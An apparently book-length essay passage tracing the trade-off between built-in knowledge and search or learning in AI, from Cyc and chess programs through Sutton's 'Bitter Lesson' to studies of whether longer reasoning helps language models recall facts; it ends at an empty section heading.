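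Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, had a more basic objection. He compared the proposed system to an electric encyclopedia and argued that the meaning of a sentence depends partly on who is using it and in what circumstances. "The shop shuts in an hour" is useful only to someone who knows what time it is and which shop the speaker means. Storing more sentences does not supply that connection to the world. The objection is weaker for a program that advises a person, who can supply the connection, than for one that has to act for itself.

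### What happened to Cyc

Lenat had begun to test the breadth hypothesis in 1984 with Cyc, a project to write down common sense in a form that a computer could reason with. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) expected it to solve two problems together, the brittleness of expert systems and the labour of building them. They expected the labour to fall as the knowledge base grew, because people usually add a new idea by copying a similar entry and editing the differences, and a larger knowledge base is more likely to contain a similar entry.

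Cyc was meant to do some of that editing by analogy. If its knowledge base recorded that treating a disease resembles fighting a war, and included a rule about sending infiltrators to undermine the enemy, it could detect that medicine had no matching rule and propose one.

The team worked through encyclopedia articles, looking mainly for the knowledge that the writer had assumed every reader already had rather than the facts printed in them. Lenat (1995) gave examples of the resulting assertions: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table.

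Writing knowledge down precisely is slow. Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings for the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. The wings might be small compared with a metre stick, small for a water bird, or small compared with the rest of the grebe. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are small in proportion to its body, compared with those of other water birds. The team had to define each meaning as a separate relation before entering the right one.

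The plan was for people to spend about a decade entering knowledge by hand, after which Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn faster by reading and eventually make discoveries of its own. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that the first stage needed under a million "frames", or structured entries, and would take about 200 person-years and $50 million. Three rough calculations supported the frame estimate. One multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each. In another, Marvin Minsky assumed that a person stores four new things an hour from birth to adulthood.

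According to Liu's *Cyc*, the project eventually reached 30 million rules and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years over four decades. That is ten times the planned labour and four times the planned money, before allowing for inflation. The plan counted frames rather than rules, so its figure of one million can't be compared directly with the 30 million. Even so, a knowledge base of this size should have passed the point where the plan expected learning to take over. Liu concludes that the system still shows no evidence of general intelligence, and that the secrecy of its owner, Cycorp, has made matters worse.

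Cyc found commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described one in finance, where Cyc flagged possible insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc contained the rule that people who sit together know each other. Lenat wanted Cyc to make this sort of inference. But even after thirty years, Cycorp's staff still had to interview experts, read company documents and put the knowledge into Cyc for each new client, much as they would when building an ordinary expert system.

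Cyc is usually judged a failure, and it did fail as a plan for building a general intelligence, but it's less clear what that failure refutes. The breadth hypothesis says that a system needs a vast stock of everyday knowledge to cope with surprises. The Cyc plan adds that people must write the first large part of that stock by hand, and that learning will then accelerate. Language models are strong evidence against this addition, since they acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without anyone entering it first. If anything, they support the breadth hypothesis, because they became much more flexible than expert systems as they absorbed knowledge of nearly every subject.

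Stephen Wolfram, who created the mathematical software Mathematica, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but blamed its logical framework for its shortcomings. He took the project to show that capturing the world requires more than logic (*Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, 2023). Cyc alone can't settle whether he is right, because it had no track record on public benchmarks. Outsiders could not tell whether it fell short because its logic was too weak, its knowledge was still too thin, or its methods for finding the relevant rules were too slow.

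### How much another move of search is worth

Researchers could measure chess ability easily and objectively, which they could not do for common sense. They could have two versions of a program play each other and count the results. Chess players also have Elo ratings, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent, counting a draw as half a point.

Ken Thompson used this method in the late 1970s on his program Belle. He played two copies against each other that were identical except that one searched one ply (a single move by one side) deeper. They played twenty games at each pair of depths. The three-ply copy scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply copy, and the four-ply copy scored 5.5 against the five-ply copy. In a second experiment, he played every depth from four to nine plies against every other.

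Thompson concluded that each extra ply of search added about 250 rating points up to a rating of roughly 2,000, and less after that. Each extra ply took around 5.5 times as much computation, so even below 2,000, steady gains in strength required exponentially more computation. By his rule of thumb, each doubling of speed added about 100 points.

Twenty games are too few to show exactly where the curve bends. A score of four out of twenty corresponds to a gap of about 240 rating points, and a score of five and a half to about 170. Each score has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the apparent decline in the gap could easily be chance.

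Heinz (2000) repeated the test in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, with 17,150 games played by the commercial program Fritz 6. After one calibration match, the program played seven matches against a version of itself that searched one ply deeper, covering depths from five to twelve plies. Each match had between 1,050 and 3,000 games. The deeper version's advantage shrank as both versions searched further, and the result was statistically significant at the 95 percent level.

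The deeper version won less often, but it drew more games rather than losing more. This suggests that the returns diminished partly because a shallower version that already avoids serious mistakes gives the deeper one little to exploit. The result partly reflects chess, where competent play often ends in a draw, and might be different in a game without draws.

Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, had already made a similar point by comparing chess with Othello and checkers. They studied programs that fall between perfect knowledge and exhaustive search. Using a new measure, the "noisy oracle", they found a consistent trade-off between search and knowledge in all three games. Earlier chess experiments had seemed to show strength rising linearly with search depth, which they attributed to peculiarities of chess and of the programs.

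Search and knowledge also affect each other. *Search Versus Knowledge Revisited Again* (Sadikov and Bratko, 2006) confirmed the diminishing returns from deeper search and found that the amount of knowledge in a program influences the depth at which they begin. The value of an extra ply therefore depends on how much knowledge the program already has, much as the slope of Newell's equal-performance curves varies from point to point.

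Later programs show the same diminishing returns over a much wider range of search. For Houdini 3, a strong program of about 2013, going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added about 300 rating points, while going from two million to four million added about 80. More search helped throughout that range, but the same rating gain required searching far more additional positions.

### From Deep Blue to chess without search

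In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. The match is the standard example of victory by brute force. Deep Blue's special-purpose chips examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second, far more than any earlier chess machine.

Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge written by hand. Its evaluation function scored unfinished positions using about 8,000 features, and IBM's team set most of their values by hand. Grandmasters prepared its opening moves, and it could look up exact results in endings with few pieces. An earlier version had lost to Kasparov in 1996. Before the rematch, the team made the machine faster and redesigned the evaluation function, adding well over a thousand features. Kasparov never played a version with the new speed and the old knowledge, so we can't tell from the match how much each change contributed.

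In the twenty years after Deep Blue, better pruning, move ordering and evaluation greatly reduced the search needed to play chess at world-champion level. Stockfish 8, released in 2016, still used a hand-written evaluation function. Estimates based on matches at reduced speed put its rating on a 1997 home computer at about 3,000, compared with roughly 2,860 for Kasparov at the time. That computer would have examined at most about a thousandth as many positions per second as Deep Blue. Ratings from different groups of players are only loosely comparable, but the gap in computation is large enough that the conclusion still holds.

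That improvement also depended on computation. People proposed changes to Stockfish, and volunteers lent the developers their computers to test each change over thousands of games. The developers used the results to decide which changes to keep.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, dispensed with human chess knowledge beyond the rules. It learned by playing against itself, using a neural network and a tree search that improved each other:

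1. The network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability, *P*, of being the one to play. It also gives the position a value, *v*, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win.
2. The search moves down the tree from the current position. At each step it picks the move with the highest value of *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*). Here *Q* is the average value found so far after that move, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total for all moves in the position, and *c* is a constant.
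3. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages on the way back up.
4. After 800 such passes, AlphaZero plays a move, favouring those the search tried most often.
5. When the game is over, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its values come closer to the actual result.

The formula in step 2 balances promising moves against rarely tried ones. Suppose the search has tried move A 60 times with an average of 0.10, and move B three times with an average of 0.05. The network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B only 0.1. With *c* = 1, A scores about 0.18 and B about 0.25, so the search tries B next, despite its lower average.

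Step 5 turns search results into knowledge, as chunking does in Soar, but stores it in the network's weights instead of in explicit rules. The improved network then makes the next search better. After training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, winning 155 and losing 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

AlphaZero is often called a triumph of computation over knowledge, and this is true of its training, which used thousands of specialised processors. During games it relied more on knowledge, searching a thousand times fewer positions than its opponent but judging each one much better. Evaluating a position with a large network takes far more arithmetic than applying a hand-written formula, so the difference in total computation was smaller than the difference in positions searched.

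Search still made a large difference. DeepMind measured this in Go with AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that learned in the same way. The program's rating was about 3,050 when it played the network's preferred move without looking ahead, and about 5,190 when it used search.

Stockfish's developers reached a similar combination from the opposite direction. In 2020 they kept their fast alpha-beta search and added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Most pieces stay in place on each move, so the network's first layer needs only a slight update, which makes the network fast enough to run millions of times a second. The new version was much stronger. For a few years the program used both the network and the older hand-written evaluation function, and in 2024 the developers released a version that used only the network.

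Finally, in 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested how well a network could play chess without search. They trained a network with 270 million parameters on positions from ten million human games. Stockfish had scored every legal move in each position, which gave about 15 billion examples. The network learned to predict those scores, and in a game it played the move with the best prediction. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but it did considerably worse against other programs.

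The network got its knowledge from Stockfish, which had searched each position beforehand, so this result doesn't show that search is unnecessary in chess. Lenat and Feigenbaum mentioned the idea that knowledge is "Compiled Search", and this network is a nearly literal example. Its knowledge was also incomplete in places where search would have been easy. In a completely won position, it rated many moves almost equally and could switch between them without getting closer to checkmate.

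Over these three decades, learned knowledge largely replaced hand-written evaluation, while the strongest programs kept searching. Every searching program, including AlphaZero, also still had the rules of the game encoded, so it could simulate moves and check the results of finished games without error.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, drew the best-known general conclusion from this history. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued roughly as follows:

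1. The cost of a unit of computation falls exponentially, so over slightly more than the length of a research project, far more of it becomes available.
2. Building human knowledge into a system helps in the short term, but the benefit levels off. It also tends to complicate the system in ways that make it harder to use more computation.
3. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows, apparently without limit.
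4. Therefore, researchers should build general methods for search and learning, and leave the system to discover the contents of its knowledge for itself.

He cited several fields in which search or learning had overtaken methods built on human knowledge. In chess, "massive, deep search" beat programs that tried to capture human understanding, and the same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook hand-built models of words and sounds. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. He argued that the pattern was likely to continue because the world is endlessly complicated, so any simple account of objects or space that researchers build in will leave most of it out.

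Deep Blue's chess victory supports Sutton's argument less than he claims. He contrasts the winning approach with methods based on human understanding, but Deep Blue used 8,000 hand-made features as well as fast chips. Its victory shows that a huge amount of search combined with a lot of encoded knowledge can beat a world champion. AlphaZero and later versions of Stockfish support his argument much better, because AlphaZero did not need hand-written evaluation and Stockfish eventually removed it.

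Sutton also groups search and learning together because both use computation, but they are very different for someone designing a system. Learning made hand-written chess knowledge unnecessary, whereas Deep Blue's predecessors searched without good evaluation and lost. "The Bitter Lesson" is therefore mainly an argument about where knowledge should come from. It gives little support to the idea that a system with enough time to search can manage without knowledge.

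Sutton's examples also come from fields that suit heavy computation. Board games have exact rules, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Speech and vision had huge collections of labeled recordings and images. Extra computation has much less to work with in a field that has few examples and no reliable way to test an answer. Sutton's evidence doesn't cover such fields, though he may still be right about them in the long run.

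Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. A hospital or factory that needs a system this year can accept everything he says about seventy years of research and still have good reason to write some rules. His lesson is addressed to researchers choosing what to work on, and how much it applies to others depends on how soon a general method will outperform their rules.

Sutton presented the two approaches as rivals in practice, though he granted that they "need not run counter to each other". A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that general methods had always needed human ingenuity and had only moved it to other parts of the work. Image recognition, the most famous success of learning, relied on convolutional networks, whose designers had built in the principle that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture.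 Other networks needed people to choose their structure, arrange their training and label their data. Brooks thought that labeling data built in knowledge as much as writing it directly did.

He also described an error caused by missing knowledge. A network trained for self-driving cars classified a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Recognising a colour under changing light is difficult, and the network had not learned to do it from tens of millions of training images.

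He also objected that training was becoming too expensive for anyone but large companies, that chips were improving more slowly than before, and that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts while a brain needs 20. He concluded that a fair comparison has to include all the human effort, electricity and hardware that each approach requires.

Since 2020, networks with much less built-in knowledge of images have matched or beaten convolutional ones when they had enough training data. Sutton would have predicted this result, and Brooks would have predicted that they would need larger datasets to achieve it. Total computation has continued to grow quickly, but partly because companies spend vastly more on it. Sutton's first premise relied on computation getting cheaper, and rising budgets are a less dependable reason to expect that growth to continue.

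Brooks is right that human ingenuity has only moved elsewhere, but the human effort each new task requires matters more, and general methods have reduced it a great deal. A network structure that works for millions of different images saves far more effort than a rule that works for one kind of sign. Brooks's argument is strongest where each new task still needs its own labels, tests or training environment.

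One reader commenting on Brooks's post suggested encoding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Alpha-beta pruning and the Rubik's Cube table pass this test, but Zuidema's shortcut for rook moves did not. Many rules in expert systems also fail it, because they are good advice only most of the time.

### Language models and hybrid systems

Language models fit the argument of "The Bitter Lesson" only partly. They use enormous computation and few hand-written rules, but they learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they contain human knowledge from the start.

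Sutton took the second view in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He granted that language models use massive computation, but said they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge, and thought they might run out of human data to learn from. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. Language models would then be another example of researchers relying on human knowledge because it helps at first.

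The prediction is hard to test because developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for solving problems whose answers a program can check. If such a model surpasses human experts, Sutton's supporters can credit the experience, while his critics can credit the text that made the experience useful. AlphaZero learned without human games, but it had a complete simulator of each game it played. So far, no one has been able to give a language model such a simulator for medicine or law.

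Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, reaches a different conclusion and defends neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argued that language models produce answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct, and listed 16 things a trustworthy system should be able to do. A system like Cyc can show every step of its argument and the origin of every rule it used. They proposed combining this ability with the fluency of language models.

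They also explained why such hybrids are difficult to build. The more a logical language can express, the longer it takes to reason in it. Most symbolic systems therefore use a simple language, such as a network of facts joined by labelled links, which can't easily represent what one person believes about another's intentions. Lenat and Marcus said that Cyc had overcome this trade-off and could reason in a very expressive logic in real time. Lenat was describing his own system, so the claim needs independent tests.

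In the obituary *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus wrote that Cyc would not serve as a drop-in replacement for language models, but that its goal of getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done". The part of his argument that rested on the poor reasoning of models in 2023 has lost much of its force, because later models reason far better. The part about checking remains strong, because a reader can find the exact premise that was wrong in a logical derivation, while a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. However, a derivation from a false rule is still false, even if it is easy to follow.

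More recently, Marcus has cited language models that write and run programs as examples of the hybrids he had in mind. The model writes a program, and an ordinary interpreter executes it exactly. This combines a neural network with symbols, but it isn't clear that it counts against Sutton. He argued against building in what people have discovered about a domain, which does not rule out general tools. An interpreter contains no knowledge of chemistry or tax law, and the model can use it for almost any subject. The two sides disagree about whether people should write domain knowledge, such as tax rules, into the system or let the model learn it.

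## Can more reasoning make up for missing facts?

Reasoning can replace a missing piece of knowledge only if that piece follows from something the system already has. Some tax rules follow from others, so a system that lacks them could in principle derive them from the rules it has. But a filing deadline is a date that a legislature chose, and a language model that never came across it in training can't recover it by reasoning longer about tax.

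### Facts that cannot be worked out

Proving a theorem and recalling a birthday are opposite extremes in how much extra reasoning can help. The axioms determine whether a proof is valid, so a program with enough time can search through possible proofs and use a checker to identify a correct one. A program can also list all 365 possible birthdays in an instant, but if it lacks the fact, it has no way to check which one is right. Achille and Soatto's theorem about the value of training data assumes a checker, so it doesn't apply to the birthday case.

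Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, turned this intuition into a mathematical limit. They define an arbitrary fact as the answer to a question with *m* possible answers, all equally likely in advance, where knowing the answer to one question gives no clue to any other. They measure a model's knowledge of the answer as mutual information, *I*, which is the number of bits by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The argument is short:

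1. The right answer, *A*, can influence the model only through its training data.
2. After training, the weights are fixed. Everything the model writes while it reasons, *T*, depends only on the weights, the question and chance. This is true of one long chain of reasoning and of a thousand parallel attempts.
3. The system computes its final answer, *R*, from *T*.
4. Each stage can lose information about *A* but can't add any, so *I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*A*; model).

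Step 4 is a standard result called the data-processing inequality. Another standard result, Fano's inequality, converts the limit into an error rate. If the model holds *I* bits about the answer, its chance of being wrong is at least

1 − (*I* + 1) / log<sub>2</sub> *m*.

For a birthday, log<sub>2</sub> 365 is about 8.5, so the formula gives a minimum error rate of 88 percent for a model with no information. The actual error rate for a blind guess is higher, at 99.7 percent.

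The formula is also a crude guide to accuracy when the model has some information about the answer. Suppose training has stored an average of 3.6 bits about each birthday. If the model has stored everyone's birth month and nothing more, its best guess will be right about 3 percent of the time. If it has stored 42 percent of the birthdays exactly and nothing about the rest, it will be right about 42 percent of the time. The formula allows up to 54 percent in both cases. But that limit doesn't depend on the amount of computation, so it applies however long the model reasons.

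A model may perform well below this limit. It might hold a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it, in which case more reasoning could help. Zhao and colleagues call such cases compute-limited. They call a case information-limited when the model starts with too little information. Many questions mix the two kinds of difficulty. For example, one of the researchers' test sets includes the question of which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. The model can't derive either date, but once it has recalled both, matching them is easy.

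The theorem therefore can't settle how useful longer reasoning is in practice. That depends on how much information real models encode but fail to produce, which only experiments can show.

### Fourteen models with more time to think

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models from 2025 on closed-book questions, which a model has to answer without looking anything up. The test included 800 SimpleQA questions about single obscure facts, 600 FACTS Parametric questions that resemble ordinary web searches, and 824 FRAMES questions, most of which require several facts.

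Some of the models have a reasoning-effort setting, and others accept a budget of thinking tokens. For the small open models, the researchers added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". A grading model marked each response as right, wrong or not attempted.

Longer reasoning barely improved accuracy. At high effort, o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three benchmarks. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, then gained nothing at high effort despite writing more than twice as much.

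The main exceptions were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Their accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than six points as the budget grew from 256 tokens to 1,024, because the smallest budgets had cut them off in the middle of their reasoning. Increasing the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

Wrong answers, which the study calls hallucinations, often became more common as models reasoned longer. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The share rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

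Most of these new errors, including 95 percent of those made by gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, came from questions that the model had previously left unanswered. Accuracy can rise even as such errors increase. Suppose a model answers 50 questions out of 100 and gets 20 right and 30 wrong. With more time, it attempts another 30 and gets two of them right. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would show an improvement from 20 to 22 percent, but not the increase in wrong answers from 30 to 58.

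Grok-3 mini and a small version of DeepSeek R1 gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. Here too, the main change was in how often they tried to answer. On SimpleQA, about nine in ten of the errors they avoided became "I don't know", and the rest became right answers. So raising the effort setting may make a model answer more questions or fewer, depending on the model.

When the researchers told GPT-5 mini to answer only if sure, it declined more than 80 percent of the questions, so they dropped that instruction for this model and for Claude Sonnet 4. The size of GPT-5 mini's increase is therefore not strictly comparable with the others. Accuracy seems to stay flat with or without the instruction, since GPT-5 and o3-mini also barely improved on SimpleQA without it.

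Zhao and colleagues suspect that confirmation bias partly explains the extra errors. In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked when a researcher received an honour. At low effort, it considered some possibilities and gave up. At high effort, it wrote "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and eventually became fairly confident in that year, which was wrong.

They also found that the wrong answer first appeared 46 percent of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17 percent of the way through at high effort. But the model's reasoning on this benchmark was over eight times longer at high effort, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more reasoning than it did at low effort. This makes the percentages weaker evidence of confirmation bias than they seem. The examples make confirmation bias plausible, but they come from a single model.

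Spending the extra computation on parallel attempts had a different effect. The researchers sampled up to 15 answers from each of five models and took a majority vote. Accuracy again improved little for most models, but wrong answers fell for all five, by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for the small DeepSeek model. Most of the avoided errors became "I don't know", probably because wrong guesses vary between attempts, while "I don't know" is always the same answer and can win the vote. If so, voting doesn't supply missing facts, but it helps a system answer "I don't know" when it lacks them.

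### Stored but out of reach

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues at Google (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model answered the same closed-book questions in both modes, so its stored knowledge was identical and only the reasoning differed. The questions included 1,000 from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates.

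They drew 100 answers to each question and counted how often at least one of the first *k* was right, a measure called pass@*k*. Reasoning raised pass@*k* for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it at high *k*. This is surprising because about 90 percent of the SimpleQA questions require only one fact and leave nothing to deduce. Questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning did not benefit noticeably more than the others.

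One explanation is that a language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so more text before the answer means more calculation, regardless of what the text contains. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions.

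Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the benefit did not come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA, more filler helped up to about 2,048 tokens, but performance then declined steadily as the filler grew to 16,384.

In the same study, the model's normal reasoning reached 27.9 and 56.9 percent accuracy on the two sets. If those figures are directly comparable, meaningless filler produced more than three-quarters of the gain from normal reasoning on a single attempt.

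The content of the reasoning matters too. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found few deductions but many facts related to the question. They call the effect of these facts factual priming. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra.

To separate this effect from that of extra computation, the researchers extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning and deleted any that restated the question or gave away the answer. They then gave the model the remaining facts as a short list, with reasoning turned off. The model did better with this list than with a meaningless one of similar length. On EntityQuestions, the list worked as well as the full reasoning and was far shorter.

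Priming can also mislead, because the model produces the facts itself and may get them wrong. The researchers used a model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71 percent of the time when all the facts were right, but only 32 percent of the time when at least one was wrong. Hard questions explain part of this gap, since they lead to both wrong facts and wrong answers. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

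Keeping every attempt that stated any facts, without checking them, would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 27.9 to 30.2 percent. Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all correct would have raised it to 31.3 percent, but the checker that identified these attempts could search the web, so the additional gain used information from outside the model.

In a companion study, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowledge models store but fail to produce. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted a fact as known only if the model could also answer questions about it without the passage, in two different wordings and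 in both directions. For example, the model had to name the club where Oasis played their first gig and also name the band that played its first gig at that club.

By this test, the strongest models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. With reasoning off, they still failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but could not produce directly, and at most about 20 percent of those it had not stored. This is roughly consistent with the information limit, since lucky guesses and indirect inference can account for a few successes.

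Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most-read pages. But without reasoning, it could recall only 63 percent of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85 percent of the popular ones. Reasoning improved recall of the rare facts more than recall of the popular ones.

The storage figures are probably too optimistic for other kinds of knowledge. Wikipedia is a prominent source that developers are likely to train on, and a passage of about 100 words may let a model infer a fact it has not stored. The study does not cover a company's internal documents or specialist handbooks.

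Distinguishing storage from recall helps diagnose errors. Suppose a doctor asks a model for the dose of an antibiotic for a patient with weak kidneys. The model may never have learned that the kidneys clear this drug, may have learned it but fail to recall it, or may recall it but miscalculate the dose reduction. More reasoning could plausibly correct a failed recall or a miscalculation, but if the model never learned the fact, more reasoning is more likely to produce a confident wrong dose. A wrong dose alone does not show which error occurred.

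### The first few hundred tokens

The two findings are compatible because the researchers compared different things. Gekhman and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while the main experiment by Zhao and colleagues compared some reasoning with more. The latter also ran a smaller comparison with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. These are their results on SimpleQA, in percent, with the shortest or default amount of reasoning in the "on" condition:

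| Model | Average reasoning tokens when on | Right: off → on | Wrong: off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 477 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 296 | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 534 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 618 | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 469 | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 |

With fewer than 500 tokens of reasoning, GPT-5 doubled its accuracy and gave fewer wrong answers. A further tenfold increase in reasoning barely changed its score on a measure that combines accuracy with the reliability of the answers it gave. GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell by 42 points when it began to reason, then rose by more than 15 points as it reasoned longer.

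The filler experiment, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, points to a similar range. The benefit of filler on SimpleQA peaked at about 2,048 tokens. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the same model's accuracy stopped rising at a budget of about 1,000 tokens. The measures differ, so the numbers need not match, but both suggest that the useful part of the reasoning is short.

The two small Qwen models gained no accuracy on SimpleQA, presumably because they had never stored most of the answers. Consistent with this, Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family had failed to store 85 percent of the facts, compared with 23 percent for the largest. Reasoning did make the Qwen models decline more questions, so they gave far fewer wrong answers.

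The choice of measure also makes the Google results look better. A high pass@100 means that the right answer often appeared at least once in a hundred attempts, but a user who doesn't know a person's birthday can't tell which attempt was right. Part of the improvement would therefore need a reliable checker or further training to become useful.

Training may help reasoning models recall more of the facts they already encode. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that these models don't reason as well as they could when recalling facts. Telling them to think step by step helped with factual questions, though they didn't need the instruction for mathematics or programming. Reinforcement learning on factual questions also improved their recall. The gains from reasoning could therefore plateau at a higher level as developers train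 models for this purpose, but only as far as the knowledge already in the weights allows.

### What retrieval adds

Retrieval avoids the information limit because the second step of the argument no longer holds. The model's text now depends on documents as well as on the weights, so it can include new information about the answer.

In a test by Zhao and colleagues, more reasoning helped GPT-5 mini only when it could look up new information. They gave the model the same 200 questions with and without a search tool. The questions came from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions with a fixed library of documents to search. With the tool, more reasoning effort raised accuracy from 41 to 53 percent and cut wrong answers from 17 to 8 percent. Without it, using nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage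 points.

A system that can look up facts still benefits from having many stored already. In *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible*, Blum, Hsu and colleagues (2026) represented knowledge as a network of entities linked by true facts. Answering a question means finding a path between two entities, such as from a film to its director and on to the city where the director went to school. The model has some of the links stored, possibly with errors, and each retrieval step gets another from a reliable source.

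The number of retrieval queries a model needs depends on how well connected its existing knowledge is. If that knowledge consists of many small, separate clusters in a network of *n* points, finding a path takes at least on the order of √*n* queries. Once the model knows enough correct links, most of the clusters join into one large component, and the expected number of queries no longer grows with the network. In a standard random network, this change happens when the points have more than one link each on average.

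With a million entities, √*n* is 1,000, so a model with scattered knowledge might need around a thousand queries, while one that already knows the rough outline of the subject might need only a few. The change is abrupt, which suggests that a little more prior knowledge could sometimes greatly reduce the retrieval needed. Designers therefore can't assume that a small model with a search engine will match a well-informed one, even if both can reach the same documents.

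Real knowledge is more structured than a random network, so the figure of a thousand is not a forecast. The model also assumes that the source returns accurate information, which web search often doesn't do.

### Noisy sources

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes 254 questions for which web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. DeepSeek R1 answered 22.4 percent of them correctly from memory. With Google results added to its prompt, its score fell to 11.0 percent.

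With results supplied this way, most of R1's searching lowered its accuracy, and the losses came from questions whose answers don't change quickly. Its accuracy on facts that never change fell from 33 to 15 percent, while its accuracy on fast-changing facts rose slightly, from 6 to 8 percent. Its scores for each type of question suggest that it would have scored about 23 percent overall if it had searched only for fast-changing facts, hardly better than not searching at all.

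Later models, trained to use search tools, did much better. GPT-5 mini went from 17 percent without search to 60 percent with it, and GPT-5 from 38 to 64 percent. The researchers tested both after releasing the questions, so the models might have found the answers online. Even allowing for this, the scores suggest that R1 struggled partly because of how it received and handled search results.

More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy on the hardest 111 questions. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, o3 scored 11.7, 17.1 and 14.4 percent, and o4-mini scored 6.3, 5.4 and 4.5 percent. Pham and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning can amplify misleading material from the search results. However, o4-mini's scores represent only seven, six and five correct answers, so the decline is too small to show that more reasoning did harm.

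This differs from the gain on BrowseComp-Plus, probably because of the questions. The BrowseComp-Plus library contains documents that support the right answer. *SealQA* rewrote its hardest questions until several models failed on every attempt, so low scores partly result from that selection.

Even when given only a document that supported the right answer, GPT-4.1 answered 48 percent of the questions correctly and o3-mini 57 percent, so finding the right page was only part of the problem. People also find these questions hard. Five researchers with unlimited use of Google averaged 39 percent on a sample of 50.

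### Remembered answers

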